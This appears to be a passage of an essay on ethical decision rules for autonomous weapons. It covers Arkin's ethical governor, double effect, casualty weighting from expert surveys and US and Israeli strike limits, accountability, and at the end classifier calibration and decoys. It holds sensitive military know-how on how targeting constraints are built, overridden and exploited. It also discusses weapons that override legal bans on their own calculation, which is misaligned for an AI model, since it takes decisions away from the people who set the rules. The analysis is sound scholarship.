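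Faster computing doesn't help much with that number, because it depends on what other people decide after they learn what the weapon did. An enemy who knows that the weapon makes such trades can also exploit them, for example by threatening a town until the weapon attacks a group of civilians the enemy wants dead. And if one army programs the exception because its predictions are good, armies with worse predictions are likely to claim it too. So the rule-utilitarian reply probably still holds for machines, but it is an empirical claim and would weaken if someone showed that machines could predict these wider effects reliably. Hare's reason for teaching general principles is already weaker for machines because they have no character to form, although the people who order, program and launch them do.

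### The law alone

Blum has proposed changing the law to add a defence of "humanitarian necessity". Someone who broke an absolute rule would not be criminally responsible if the act was designed to minimise harm to people other than the defendant's compatriots, could reasonably be expected to achieve this directly, and was the least harmful way to do so. Blum requires the reduction in harm to be significant because decision-makers are not good at judging lesser evils. The defence would not obviously cover the mortar case, where it matters whether the people in the town are the attacker's compatriots.

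Hayashi replies that the law has a utilitarian purpose, to reduce the suffering of war, but does not leave the calculation to each soldier. When states adopt an absolute rule, they weigh the competing interests themselves and take the decision away from commanders. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams because these uselessly aggravated the suffering of disabled men. A commander bound by the ban could not plead that the projectiles had caused no useless suffering on a particular day, even if that was true. When states want to leave room for judgement, they write it into the rule. The 1954 convention on cultural property lets them waive protection when military necessity "imperatively requires" it, and a later protocol limited when they may do so and which officials may decide.

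A weapon that overrode a ban whenever it calculated that doing so was better would be making a decision that states have taken away from soldiers. That settles the question for a legal reviewer, who has to apply the law as it stands. It doesn't show that the law is morally right, and Blum could accept Hayashi's description and still want a different law.

The simplest way to respect the states' decision is to program the weapon with only the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) recommend this in *The Future of War*, mainly because people disagree about moral theory. They cite a survey in which about 25% of philosophers were deontologists, who judge actions by duties, 23% were consequentialists, who judge them by results, and 18% were virtue ethicists, who look to good character. States have already agreed on much of the law, so regulation would be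 simpler and engineers would not have to choose a morality for everyone.

The law also avoids the question of who deserves to win. Dill and Shue (2012), in *Limiting the Killing in War*, argue that rules for combat cannot track what each person deserves. Many soldiers are unsure or mistaken about whether their cause is just, and none can tell how guilty an enemy soldier is. Even if they could, few people deserve to bleed to death from a grenade for joining a war. Dill and Shue therefore want the rules to limit killing on all sides, whoever is in the right. They start from the assumption that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces. They call this the St Petersburg assumption, after a sentence in the same declaration. On this view, soldiers may attack other soldiers as far as is militarily necessary, but may never attack civilians to break an army's will.

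This gives a clear answer in the mortar case. The weapon spares the villagers, and it doesn't need to estimate the crew's morale or judge which side's cause is just. But more people are likely to die in the town. Dill and Shue acknowledge that the rules also permit a great deal of wrongful killing of soldiers. They hold that an act can be unjustified even if the law doesn't prohibit it.

Suppose a weapon programmed to follow only the law can stop a supply truck in two ways. It can hit the engine on an empty road, which may kill the driver, or wait until the truck stops beside six sleeping soldiers and hit the truck and soldiers together. Military necessity may count against the second attack if the soldiers' deaths achieve nothing. But if killing them brings even a small advantage, the law gives the weapon little reason to prefer the first attack.

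The law also cannot be run as a program without further moral judgements. Arkin acknowledges in the UNODA chapter that ethical codes are usually abstract and imprecise, and that their rules can conflict in a particular case. For example, someone has to specify how much civilian harm the weapon should treat as "excessive", and that person makes the kind of moral choice that Umbrello and colleagues hoped to spare engineers.

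### Constraints first

A weapon could instead use the law to rule actions out and welfare to choose among the rest. Omand's weighted proposal would fit this design if the legitimacy of the target were a condition of attack, and the first design if it were only one of the trade-offs. The best-known attempt to build something similar is Arkin's *ethical governor*, which his team developed in the 2000s and tried out on a simulated drone. Its name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It works roughly as follows:

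1. The drone's control software proposes an attack. The governor sits between that software and the weapons, and checks the proposal.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The target counts as identified only if the drone's certainty exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
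3. The governor compares the statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It then looks for an obligation. Unless the rules of engagement require an attack on this kind of target, the governor blocks it, even if nothing prohibits it.
5. Finally, it searches for the weapon and release position that would destroy the target with the least damage, leaving out any that would break a prohibition. A table sets how much collateral harm is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity. If no option passes, the drone does not fire.

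In one simulation, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside the permitted zone and the drone has identified them, so the control software proposes an attack. But the governor's list includes a ban on attacking targets near cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counts as one. The governor blocks the attack and reports which constraint it applied.

Most people would probably be glad of that result, but it came about only because the governor protects the cemetery. The governor has no rule about mourners, so if the soldiers had held the funeral in an open field, the drone would have gone on to the remaining steps and might have attacked.

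Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* compares the case with the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. Howard says that a drone of Arkin's design would not have fired at the hospital on its own, but this is true only if somebody had loaded the right coordinates or the drone had recognised the hospital's markings. Howard also mistakenly calls the component that blocks fire the "Ethical Adaptor". In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) distinguish the governor, which restricts what the system does, from the adaptor, which changes its behaviour through simulated moral emotions.

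In a second simulation, no prohibition blocks the attack outright. The drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment building on another and a parked taxi nearby. The governor rejects release positions that would damage either building and selects one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. The team invented the figures for permitted harm, and the design assumes that the drone can identify its targets accurately.

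The last step resembles welfare maximisation because it minimises estimated casualties and damage, and its table crudely tests whether the target is worth the harm. However, the governor never estimates how many lives destroying the convoy would save, so it cannot calculate whether an attack would do more good than waiting or holding fire. A designer would have to add that comparison to turn the governor into a constraints-first welfare rule. The obligation in step 4 could stay as a further condition, so that the weapon fired only if its commander had ordered such attacks and this one was expected to do more good than the alternatives.

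No calculation of benefits can override a constraint in the governor, but a human operator can. Changing the stored law of war requires a special "two-key" permission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) discuss the implications of such overrides and describe a separate component, the responsibility advisor. A reviewer should therefore ask who can switch off each prohibition and whether the weapon records it when someone does.

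In the mortar case, a constraints-first weapon would spare the villagers for the same reason a law-only weapon would. The two weapons differ in the supply truck case, where the constraints-first weapon would hit the engine on the empty road if that killed fewer people and killing the soldiers would not save lives elsewhere.

**Double effect.** Another way to write the constraints starts from the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm that someone brings about deliberately, as an end or a means, from harm that they foresee as a side effect. The bystanders near the launcher would die as a side effect, since a strike would stop the launcher just as well if they were elsewhere, whereas the villagers' deaths would be the means of making the crew give up.

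Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translated the doctrine into formal logic, so that engineers could build a system around it or use it to check an existing one. A later version appears in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), which is about guns that lock themselves against a murderer and not about battlefield weapons. It permits an action only if:

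- the action is not forbidden in itself;
- its net good is greater than some positive minimum, written γ;
- the agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- the bad effects are not the means to the good ones;
- the agent would rather not have had to act, if there are bad effects.

The minimum, γ, stops a weapon from killing people for a tiny expected gain. In the launcher example, a strike is better than leaving the vehicle alone when p, the probability that it is a launcher, exceeds 0.30. Requiring the strike to save at least one life on average raises the threshold to 0.40, and requiring at least two raises it to 0.50. But the conditions only identify permissible actions. A strike might meet them at p = 0.55 even though waiting would lead to fewer deaths, so the weapon would still need the welfare calculation to choose between the two.

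The conditions about intention are harder to apply to a machine. If a program makes an explicit plan, an engineer can check whether someone's death is a step towards the goal, but a trained network may have no such plan. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their method works with any system that exposes a few parameters, but that requirement may be hard for some systems to meet. Bringsjord and colleagues leave formalising the last condition, about what the agent would rather do, to future work.

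Nagel raises the problem that the same attack can be described in different ways, and even a perfect view of the plan would not solve it. Suppose an air force bombs a village of 100 people because it believes that 20 of them are guerrillas. One can say that it killed everyone in the village as a means of killing the guerrillas, or that it bombed the area where the guerrillas were and the other 80 people died as a side effect. A logic program will approve or reject the attack depending on which description it is given. Double effect is therefore useful as an extra check, but it looks too easy to manipulate to replace a plain ban on attacking civilians and on indiscriminate attacks.

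### Habits learned from examples

Howard thinks that Arkin's approach is a good beginning but that nobody can write a rule for every battlefield situation. He proposes adding machine learning to the rules, so that weapons acquire moral habits from experience, much as children do. The idea comes from virtue ethics, which puts good character before rules or results. This training might help with situations that lawyers can recognise but struggle to define, such as a wounded soldier who is trying to surrender but can't raise his arms.

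According to Howard, Arkin objects that a neural network is a "black box". The machine could not give a moral justification for its actions, and its operator could not reliably predict them. Howard replies that humans are unpredictable too, and that the reasons they give are often rationalisations made up afterwards. He asks why we should demand more of robots, and points to research on explaining the decisions of AI systems.

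This reply isn't very convincing for weapons. An explanation constructed afterwards may sound sensible without showing what caused the decision, and a reviewer needs to know the cause to predict the next attack. A soldier's bad habits also affect only that soldier's actions, whereas an army can copy a trained network, faults included, into thousands of drones. In the mortar case, nobody could say in advance whether the network had learned "never aim at civilians" or "do what saves the most lives", because most of its training examples would fit both.

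Learned habits look safer inside a system of constraints, which is close to what Howard means by supplementing Arkin's rules. The network could propose actions, and a governor could block the forbidden ones without any information about how the network produced them. But the governor would still need a way to identify civilians, and if that is also a trained network, the governor would not catch its mistakes.

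### Who bears the risk

Constraints on aiming at civilians do not settle how much accidental risk a weapon may impose on them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without relying on total welfare. They use an example in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are likely. A government could choose one of these policies:

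| Policy | Effect on risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million people's risk falls to 1 in 19 million; 1 million people's risk rises to 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million people face no risk; the other 10 million face 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| H | Everyone's risk falls to 1 in 2 million | 10 |

A rule that only counts deaths ranks F above E. Simpson and Müller object to F because it puts a million people in greater danger for the benefit of others. G is unequal but makes everyone safer, so each person has a reason to accept it if H is not available. Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to G because the army's own soldiers avoid the risk of combat, and civilians on the other side may also be safer, provided the weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers would.

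Simpson and Müller therefore allow such weapons only if they pose less risk to non-combatants than an all-human army would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows. A welfare-maximising rule does not guarantee that the first condition is met. If a weapon saved 100 of its owner's soldiers but killed 20 more civilians than an all-human force would have, it would do well in a calculation that treats all lives equally but fail that condition.

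Averages can hide the same problem among civilians. A weapon might make most of them safer but increase the danger to farmers whose tools look like rifles from the air. Simpson and Müller want a policy to be justifiable to each person affected, so it seems the farmers' risk has to fall too. A reviewer should ask for figures on such groups as well as for the whole population.

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault, as when a properly built bridge collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. But not every mistaken killing should be excused as bad luck. A machine has no duties and so cannot wrong anyone, but civilians still have a right not to be killed, which holds against the people who built, approved and launched the machine. In Simpson and Müller's scheme, public authorities must set the required reliability, engineers must meet it, and commanders must use the weapon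 only in the conditions for which it was designed. They accept that somebody may still owe compensation even when everyone has met these duties.

### Applying the same standard to fielding the weapon

Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons with an all-human army fighting the same war. But some wars might not happen if the attacker had to send its own soldiers. Someone who thinks welfare should decide each shot must also use it to decide whether to buy and deploy the weapons, and the answer to that question may be different.

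Umbrello and colleagues support autonomous weapons, but they raise the concern that each of the weapons' potential advantages (low cost, effectiveness, expendability and precision) may make it easier for a government to start or prolong a war. Suppose the weapons halve civilian deaths in each war, from 1,000 to 500. If there are then three wars instead of one, the total rises to 1,500. With these figures, the weapons do more harm than good to civilians if they more than double the number of wars, even if every shot maximises expected welfare.

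Umbrello and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons might deter attacks, and might replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent without the risk of a nuclear winter. But their example of the threat includes swarms that would poison an enemy's streams and set fire to its farms. They also recommend that autonomous weapons follow only the law of war. Such weapons could not carry out that threat, so an enemy who knew how they worked would have no reason to believe it.

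Nobody has a reliable estimate of how such weapons would change the number or length of wars. The calculation could therefore be wrong in either direction, but that doesn't justify assuming that they would have no effect. A proposer who claims that a weapon will save lives overall should state how many wars they assume with the weapon and how many without it.

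## Setting the weights on lives and military advantage

Besides the expected number of wars and the actions the law rules out, the welfare calculation requires a value for each death and each military gain. Deaths and military gains have no common unit. In BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, the former military lawyer Geoffrey Corn says that commanders have no table with entries such as "a tank is worth two civilian casualties". A welfare-maximising weapon needs such a table or an equivalent.

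### Is there a common unit?

Philosophers call two things incommensurable when no single scale measures both. People's responses to small changes are one reason to think that lives and military advantage are incommensurable. A commander might be unable to decide whether destroying a headquarters would justify 50 civilian deaths. If the military advantage exactly balanced those deaths, one death more or less would settle the matter. But the commander would probably be just as undecided at 49 or 51, which suggests that no exact exchange rate exists.

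The usual reply is that commanders compare lives with military advantage whenever they decide on a strike. Someone who approves an attack that will probably kill four civilians has judged that the target is worth those deaths. Hurka, in *Proportionality and Necessity*, accepts that nobody can make these judgements with complete precision, but he thinks some cases are clear. For example, he thinks a military intervention that prevented the Rwandan genocide would undeniably have been proportionate.

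The reply shows that people can make these choices, but not that a definite number underlies them. If a commander accepts four deaths to destroy a fuel depot but refuses 20, the limit is somewhere in between, and the commander's values may not determine where. The commander can leave it undecided until a case with 12 deaths arises, but a designer has to set it in advance, and the resulting figure will look more exact than the judgement it came from.

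The law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer suggests stating military advantage, where possible, as the number of lives an attack would save on both sides. He makes this proposal in a response to Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel's *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (2019). It would suit a welfare-maximising rule well, though Kremnitzer admits that the estimates are difficult. To guard against wishful thinking, he also suggests asking how many of our own civilians the enemy could justifiably kill to gain a similar advantage over us.

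Counting only lives, however, leaves out harms such as the loss of political freedom. Hurka considers an invader who would take over a country and replace its government but kill nobody who did not resist. Resistance would lead to deaths and save no lives. Hurka thinks it can still be justified, partly because millions of people would lose their political freedom and their losses add up. A proposer who agrees must also give political freedom a weight, which again requires comparing unlike things.

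### Whose deaths count for how much

A strictly welfare-maximising rule gives every death the same weight. Just war theory, the traditional account of when and how people may fight, gives some deaths more weight than others, and Hurka sets out where these weights differ.

Hurka's rate of roughly one to one between an army's own soldiers and enemy civilians is only a starting point. Soldiers accepted a risk when they enlisted, which lowers their weight, but their country owes them special care, which raises it. Hurka thinks these considerations "perhaps" balance. But the rate applies to choosing whom to save. To justify killing n civilians, an army must save "rather more than n + 1" of its soldiers, because killing people is worse than failing to save them.

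Hurka supports that last step with the intuition that a government may rescue its own citizens from a natural disaster even if it could have rescued a larger number of foreigners instead, but may not kill that many foreigners to protect the same citizens from terrorists. A utilitarian can answer that the foreigners die either way, and Hurka's argument is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't share the intuition. Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, find that international law also gives no clear answer on how far a state may go to protect its soldiers when doing so means more civilian deaths.

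Enemy soldiers count for very little in just war theory. According to Hurka, standard military views allow an army to kill a hundred or even a thousand of them if that is necessary to save one of its own. He compares soldiers to boxers, who agree to let each other do things in the ring that would be assault outside it. The comparison fits volunteers best. On a strict view, conscripts count no more than volunteers, because they could have fled or gone to prison. On a more lenient view, their deaths weigh more, so the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 should have accepted greater risks when it faced teenage conscripts than when it faced the Republican Guard. A weapon will rarely be able to tell conscripts from volunteers, so someone must choose one weight for a whole army or unit.

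A hypothetical strike shows how much these choices matter. It would save ten of the attacker's soldiers and kill six enemy civilians and 20 enemy soldiers. The weights are also hypothetical, because Hurka gives no figures.

| Weights | Weighted deaths from striking | Better than holding fire (10)? |
|---|---|---|
| Every death counts as one | 26 | No |
| Enemy soldiers count zero | 6 | Yes |
| Enemy soldiers count zero; each civilian killed counts 1.5 | 9 | Yes |
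| Enemy soldiers count one tenth; each civilian killed counts 1.5 | 11 | No |
| Enemy soldiers count zero; each civilian killed counts 2 | 12 | No |

Someone has defended something like each of these, so a proposer who wanted a particular answer could probably find respectable weights that gave it.

The enemy may also share the blame for the civilians' presence. Hurka would partly discount the deaths of people who volunteer as human shields, but he leaves open how to count the deaths of civilians whom the enemy endangers against their will. International law seems to forbid a discount, but an American artillery commander in Iraq in 2003 held Iraqi soldiers responsible for any civilian deaths in Nasiriyah, because they had drawn the marines into the city. A welfare-maximising rule gives no reason to discount either group's deaths, since the victims lose as much whoever is to blame.

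### What a military gain is worth

The value of a military gain depends on the rest of the war. Suppose an enemy division can cross a river by either of two bridges. Destroying the first achieves almost nothing while the other stands, but destroying the second then stops the division. A fixed value for each type of target, like the price tags on military hardware described earlier, would be the same for both bridges. To value them more accurately, a weapon would need information about what other units had already hit and what they planned to hit next.

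Hurka ties the value of military advantage to the reason for the war. In his view, an attack can be justified only by what it contributes to a just cause, such as stopping an invasion, or to a few other aims that become legitimate once a war has such a cause. These include disarming the aggressor, deterring future ones and ending lesser abuses, such as the Taliban's oppression of Afghan women. Economic benefits may count if they result from achieving the cause, as when driving an aggressor out of captured oilfields prevents a recession, but not if they come from the means, as when arms spending ends a recession. The pleasure that bored soldiers take in combat and the benefit of testing a technology with civilian uses never count.

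Hurka excludes far fewer harms than benefits. For example, he counts damage to the world economy against a war however it comes about. A welfare-maximising rule counts every harm and benefit, so in principle it would credit a strike with the useful data it produced. A proposer who finds that repellent can list benefits that the weapon must ignore, but this gives up part of the welfare-maximising principle.

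Hurka's account also implies that an aggressor's attacks are never proportionate, because they produce no benefit that counts. This contradicts the common assumption that the rules of combat do not depend on who is in the right. On Hurka's account, an army that assigns a value to its own victory assumes that its cause is good.

### Asking experts

If nobody can deduce the weights, a proposer might ask experts. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how well experts agree. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Statman and colleagues describe the same experiment in detail in their own report.

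Participants read about a country fighting off an unjust invasion. After two weeks of heavy losses, its army has a chance to bomb the invader's main headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value. In another scenario, the target is a fairly small air base, one of three that the invader has. In both scenarios, the target is next to a densely populated area, the chance will probably be gone tomorrow, and there is no less harmful way to gain the same advantage.

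Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could then allow the attack only if it put no civilians at risk, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, name a maximum number of deaths, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer. The researchers also varied details that should have made no difference, such as the order of the scenarios and whether the attack was in the past or the future. They told some participants that about 30 civilians would die, to see whether their answers would move towards that figure.

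These are the maximum numbers of civilian deaths that participants named:

| | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters, middle half of answers | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half of answers | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |

The academics and officers understood the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But they disagreed on how many deaths to accept. Even the middle half of the academics' limits for the headquarters differed by a factor of ten. An attack that would kill 100 civilians is within the median academic's limit, but it would kill twice as many as the median officer would accept.

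Neither academic field nor combat experience explained the spread. Nationality explained some of it, because American academics and officers named higher numbers than the others and disagreed more among themselves. The order of the scenarios affected the academics' answers, but the researchers found no such effect on officers. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the missing weight as a coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths, and concludes, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be".

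A proposer could hide this disagreement by reporting an average. The academics' mean for the headquarters was 2,027 deaths, because a few of them named enormous numbers, and the officers' mean was 11,448. A reviewer should ask for the spread and the number of people who answered. Only 66 of the 289 academics named a number for the headquarters. The rest presumably rejected the target, chose an extreme or felt unable to answer, which may mean that many experts doubt such a number exists. Anyone who tests a language model against a casualty threshold must also say whose threshold it is.

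But some of the disagreement may have been about facts. In the scenarios, nobody could predict exactly how the attack would affect the war, so one participant may have imagined it saving thousands of lives and another a few dozen. Kremnitzer lists such differences among the likely causes of the disagreement, along with the vagueness of the law and conflicting moral intuitions. Telling participants how many lives the attack would save would help separate these causes and make their answers more useful to a weapon's designer.

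Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman suggest that armies might hold back in doubtful cases unless the state's existence is at stake. A designer could build in this caution by running the calculation with a range of weights and allowing a strike only if it passed with all of them. If the range came from the middle half of the officers' answers, the limit for the headquarters would be 30 deaths rather than 200. But as Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman recognise, holding back also harms people if the headquarters goes on directing attacks on towns.

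Another response is to stop looking for a number. The law professor Amichai Cohen would judge whether the attacker gathered intelligence, planned to spare civilians, warned them where possible, left the decision to the best-informed person and investigated afterwards. He points out that international courts have never convicted anyone merely because the civilian toll was excessive. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, turns to virtue ethics instead. Either approach may be a good way to judge a commander, but neither provides a weight to use in a formula.

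### Reading the weights off past practice

A proposer could also look at what armies do instead of what people say. The best-known figures come from the American *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to ask a superior for approval. Defense Daily traces it to 7 October 2001, when an American drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. A military lawyer objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians, and Omar drove away. US Central Command then held a conference to set limits in advance.

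The value was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and as low as one in Afghanistan during the later American troop surge, according to BuzzFeed News. For years under President Obama, it was zero for most targets. By December 2016, commanders fighting Islamic State could authorise strikes that might kill up to 10 civilians, as Nick McDonell recounts in the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian casualties are not inevitable* (2017). The Pentagon dropped the values in 2018 because it did not find them "either effective or useful".

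These figures reflect more than how the military weighed civilian lives against military advantage. McDonell attributes the zero for Afghanistan to the damage that civilian deaths did to relations with the Afghan government. The value also determined who could approve a strike, not whether the strike was lawful. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that he had woken General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a limit of 15, and that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". The official limit was therefore lower than what the military would accept for a sufficiently important target.

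For ordinary strikes, the limit was much higher than the number of deaths planners expected. McDonell multiplies the 4,589 airstrikes that the coalition acknowledged in 2016 by 10 and gets 45,890 permitted deaths. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, had counted at least 2,831. The multiplication assumes that the limit was 10 all year, which it probably wasn't, but the larger problem is that we can infer little about what a typical strike was worth from a limit that applied to every strike.

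The figures reported for Gaza show how quickly such limits can change. Kingsley (2024) gives the following sequence in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

| Period | Civilians whom officers could put at risk |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none; sometimes up to five; rarely 10 or more |
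| From 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 in each strike, even on the lowest-ranking fighters |
| From 8 October | Also a total of 500 a day across all strikes |
| From 10 October | No daily total |
| From November 2023 | Half the previous number for low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat |

Senior commanders occasionally knowingly put more than 100 civilians at risk in a single strike to kill a Hamas leader. Fortune (2024) had already reported a claim by +972 Magazine that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules but said it had followed the law, and cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the fighters hiding among civilians and the tunnels beneath Gaza.

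A designer who derived a weight from this record would get a different one depending on the month. A senior officer told the *Times* that the rules changed because the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat. Hurka's account allows for this in principle, since it permits an army to do more harm when more is at stake. But the same limit of 20 applied to rocket factories and lookouts, which can't have been equally valuable targets. Past practice includes an army's mistakes and crimes as well as its considered judgements, so the designer needs an independent standard to decide which strikes to learn from.

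### Deciding in advance

Experts and past practice can suggest weights, but somebody with authority has to choose them. Governments could do this before a war, when they have time to consult. Kremnitzer proposes a forum of experienced commanders, prosecutors, public defenders and judges, with mock trials to provide the guidance that courts have not. He would permit an attack only if the realistic military advantage was significantly more important than the harm to civilians. *Determining Excessiveness and a Plea for Tilting the Balance Towards Humanity* (Boogaard, 2019) also argues for giving civilian harm more weight than is traditional, and for considering an attack's probability of success.

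Politicians may not keep to a peacetime rule once a war starts. The Obama White House required near certainty that some strikes would not harm civilians. After American bombing in Syria reportedly killed women and children in 2014, a spokeswoman told reporters, according to PBS, that the standard applied only "outside areas of active hostilities". The standard therefore did not cover the places where most of the bombing was happening.

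A later government can also reverse the decision. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy that called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and also lowered the authorisation level for lethal force. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, August 2026) reported that the military had killed hundreds of non-combatants since then and that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration. Elected governments are entitled to change such policies, but with an autonomous weapon they could do so overnight through a software update, possibly without anyone outside the armed forces noticing.

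There is also a serious argument for keeping the weights secret. Colonel Steve Warren, then an army spokesman, told McDonell that the military protected its cut-off values because an enemy who knew them could surround targets with enough civilians to prevent a strike. The risk is greater with autonomous weapons, because thousands of copies would use the same number and an enemy might work it out by watching them. But secrecy would also prevent the public from debating the weights. A compromise would be to publish outer limits and let a court or a parliamentary committee inspect the exact weights. The committee could then check whether the announced policy matched the numbers in force on particular dates. According to BuzzFeed News, officials under Obama kept talking about zero casualties while they quietly loosened the limits.

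### Who answers for the weights

Omand would hold responsible the commander who set the weights, whom the weapon's log would identify. In American practice, however, the president and the defence secretary approved the cut-off values and field commanders worked within them, so the commander may be the wrong person. Gersten recalls that values were preset partly so that lawyers "could be told to stand down". Fixing a number in advance can therefore shield everyone involved, because the commander kept within the limit and the politicians who approved it never saw the strike.

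In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2026) objects to building responsibility into technology. She traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return, and understands responsibility as a relation in which one person answers to another and treats everyone affected as a human being rather than a datapoint. Making a system comply with the law does not create that relation, and by this standard neither does recording a commander's name in the log.

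Omand could reply that nobody can demand an explanation for a decision they cannot reconstruct, so a log at least makes it possible to demand one. This seems right, but somebody has to keep the log, read it and have the power to ask questions. More detailed logs would not have fixed the following failures. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database. Kingsley found that Israeli reviews after strikes rarely tried to count civilian deaths. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon had authority to spend $3 million a year on payments for civilian harm and in one year paid nothing.

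Omand's proposal has more trouble when the weight is reasonable but an estimate is wrong. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers. The bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer found that the general would have refused if he had known. If a weapon estimates that such a strike will kill no civilians, its decision rule will permit the strike whether its weights allow one civilian death or ten for killing two snipers.

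When an estimate was wrong, blaming whoever set the weights would be unfair and would distract investigators from the error. It would make more sense to name one person to answer for the weights and another to answer for the method of estimation, and to hold the commander who launches the weapon responsible for using it only where both are suitable. The log would also have to record each estimate's source and age.

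The person who sets the weights needs to know how accurate the estimates are. If strikes kill twice as many civilians as the software predicts, a limit of 10 civilian deaths in effect allows 20. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to produce statistics on how well a particular estimation tool reduced civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that the differences between predicted and actual harm made such statistics necessary. A commander who sets a limit of 10 knowing that nobody has checked the estimates bears some responsibility for the extra deaths, even if the limit looks reasonable in the log.

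## Judging what the target is when the enemy deceives

The probability that a vehicle is a missile launcher, p, needs checking as well as the casualty estimates. The calculations so far have taken p as given, but the weapon has to estimate it from sensor readings, and the enemy will try to make those readings misleading.

### From sensor readings to a probability

An autonomous weapon attacks when its sensor readings meet the conditions in its *target profile*. Richard Moyes's paper *Target profiles* (2019), written for the British campaign group Article 36, gives examples from existing weapons. Many landmines respond to weight, some anti-armour munitions to the shape of a heat source, and certain torpedoes to sound.

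A profile rarely matches what its users intend to hit. A common type of anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kg, which includes children as well as soldiers. An anti-vehicle mine may need 150 kg, so fewer things set it off, but a tractor still will. Narrowing the profile further makes the weapon miss real targets whose readings don't quite fit. Moyes also considers a weapon that seeks the heat of vehicle engines. A commander who wants to hit armoured vehicles needs to know that civilian vehicles fit the same profile. Otherwise, the commander cannot judge what the weapon will do on a road that both use.

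The mine's spring gives only a yes or a no. A more elaborate weapon may use a *classifier*, software trained on labelled images to sort new ones. It typically gives each image a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 for "launcher" does not necessarily mean there is a 95% probability that the image shows a launcher. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern networks are often overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their scores suggest.

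To turn scores into probabilities, evaluators have to *calibrate* them against cases in which they know the truth. Suppose the classifier gave 200 vehicles a score of about 0.95, and 140 of them turned out to be launchers. The decision rule should then treat a score of 0.95 as a probability of 0.70. In the launcher example, the strike threshold was 0.90 when each bystander counted three times, so the weapon would fire if it used the raw score but not if it used the corrected one.

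A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be useless. If half the vehicles in a trial are launchers, software that gives every vehicle a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish launchers from other vehicles. Calibration also holds only for the mix of vehicles the evaluators used, and an enemy can change that mix.

### What decoys do to the calculation

Suppose a detector flags 95% of real launchers and 60% of decoys. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a flagged object is real:

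> p = flagged launchers ÷ (flagged launchers + flagged decoys)

With 100 launchers and 100 decoys, the detector flags 95 launchers and 60 decoys, so p is 95 ÷ 155, or 0.61. If the enemy puts out another 300 decoys, p falls to 0.28.

| Decoys per launcher | Launchers flagged (of 100) | Decoys flagged | p for a flagged object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 95 | 60 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 95 | 180 | 0.35 |
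| 4 | 95 | 240 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 95 | 600 | 0.14 |

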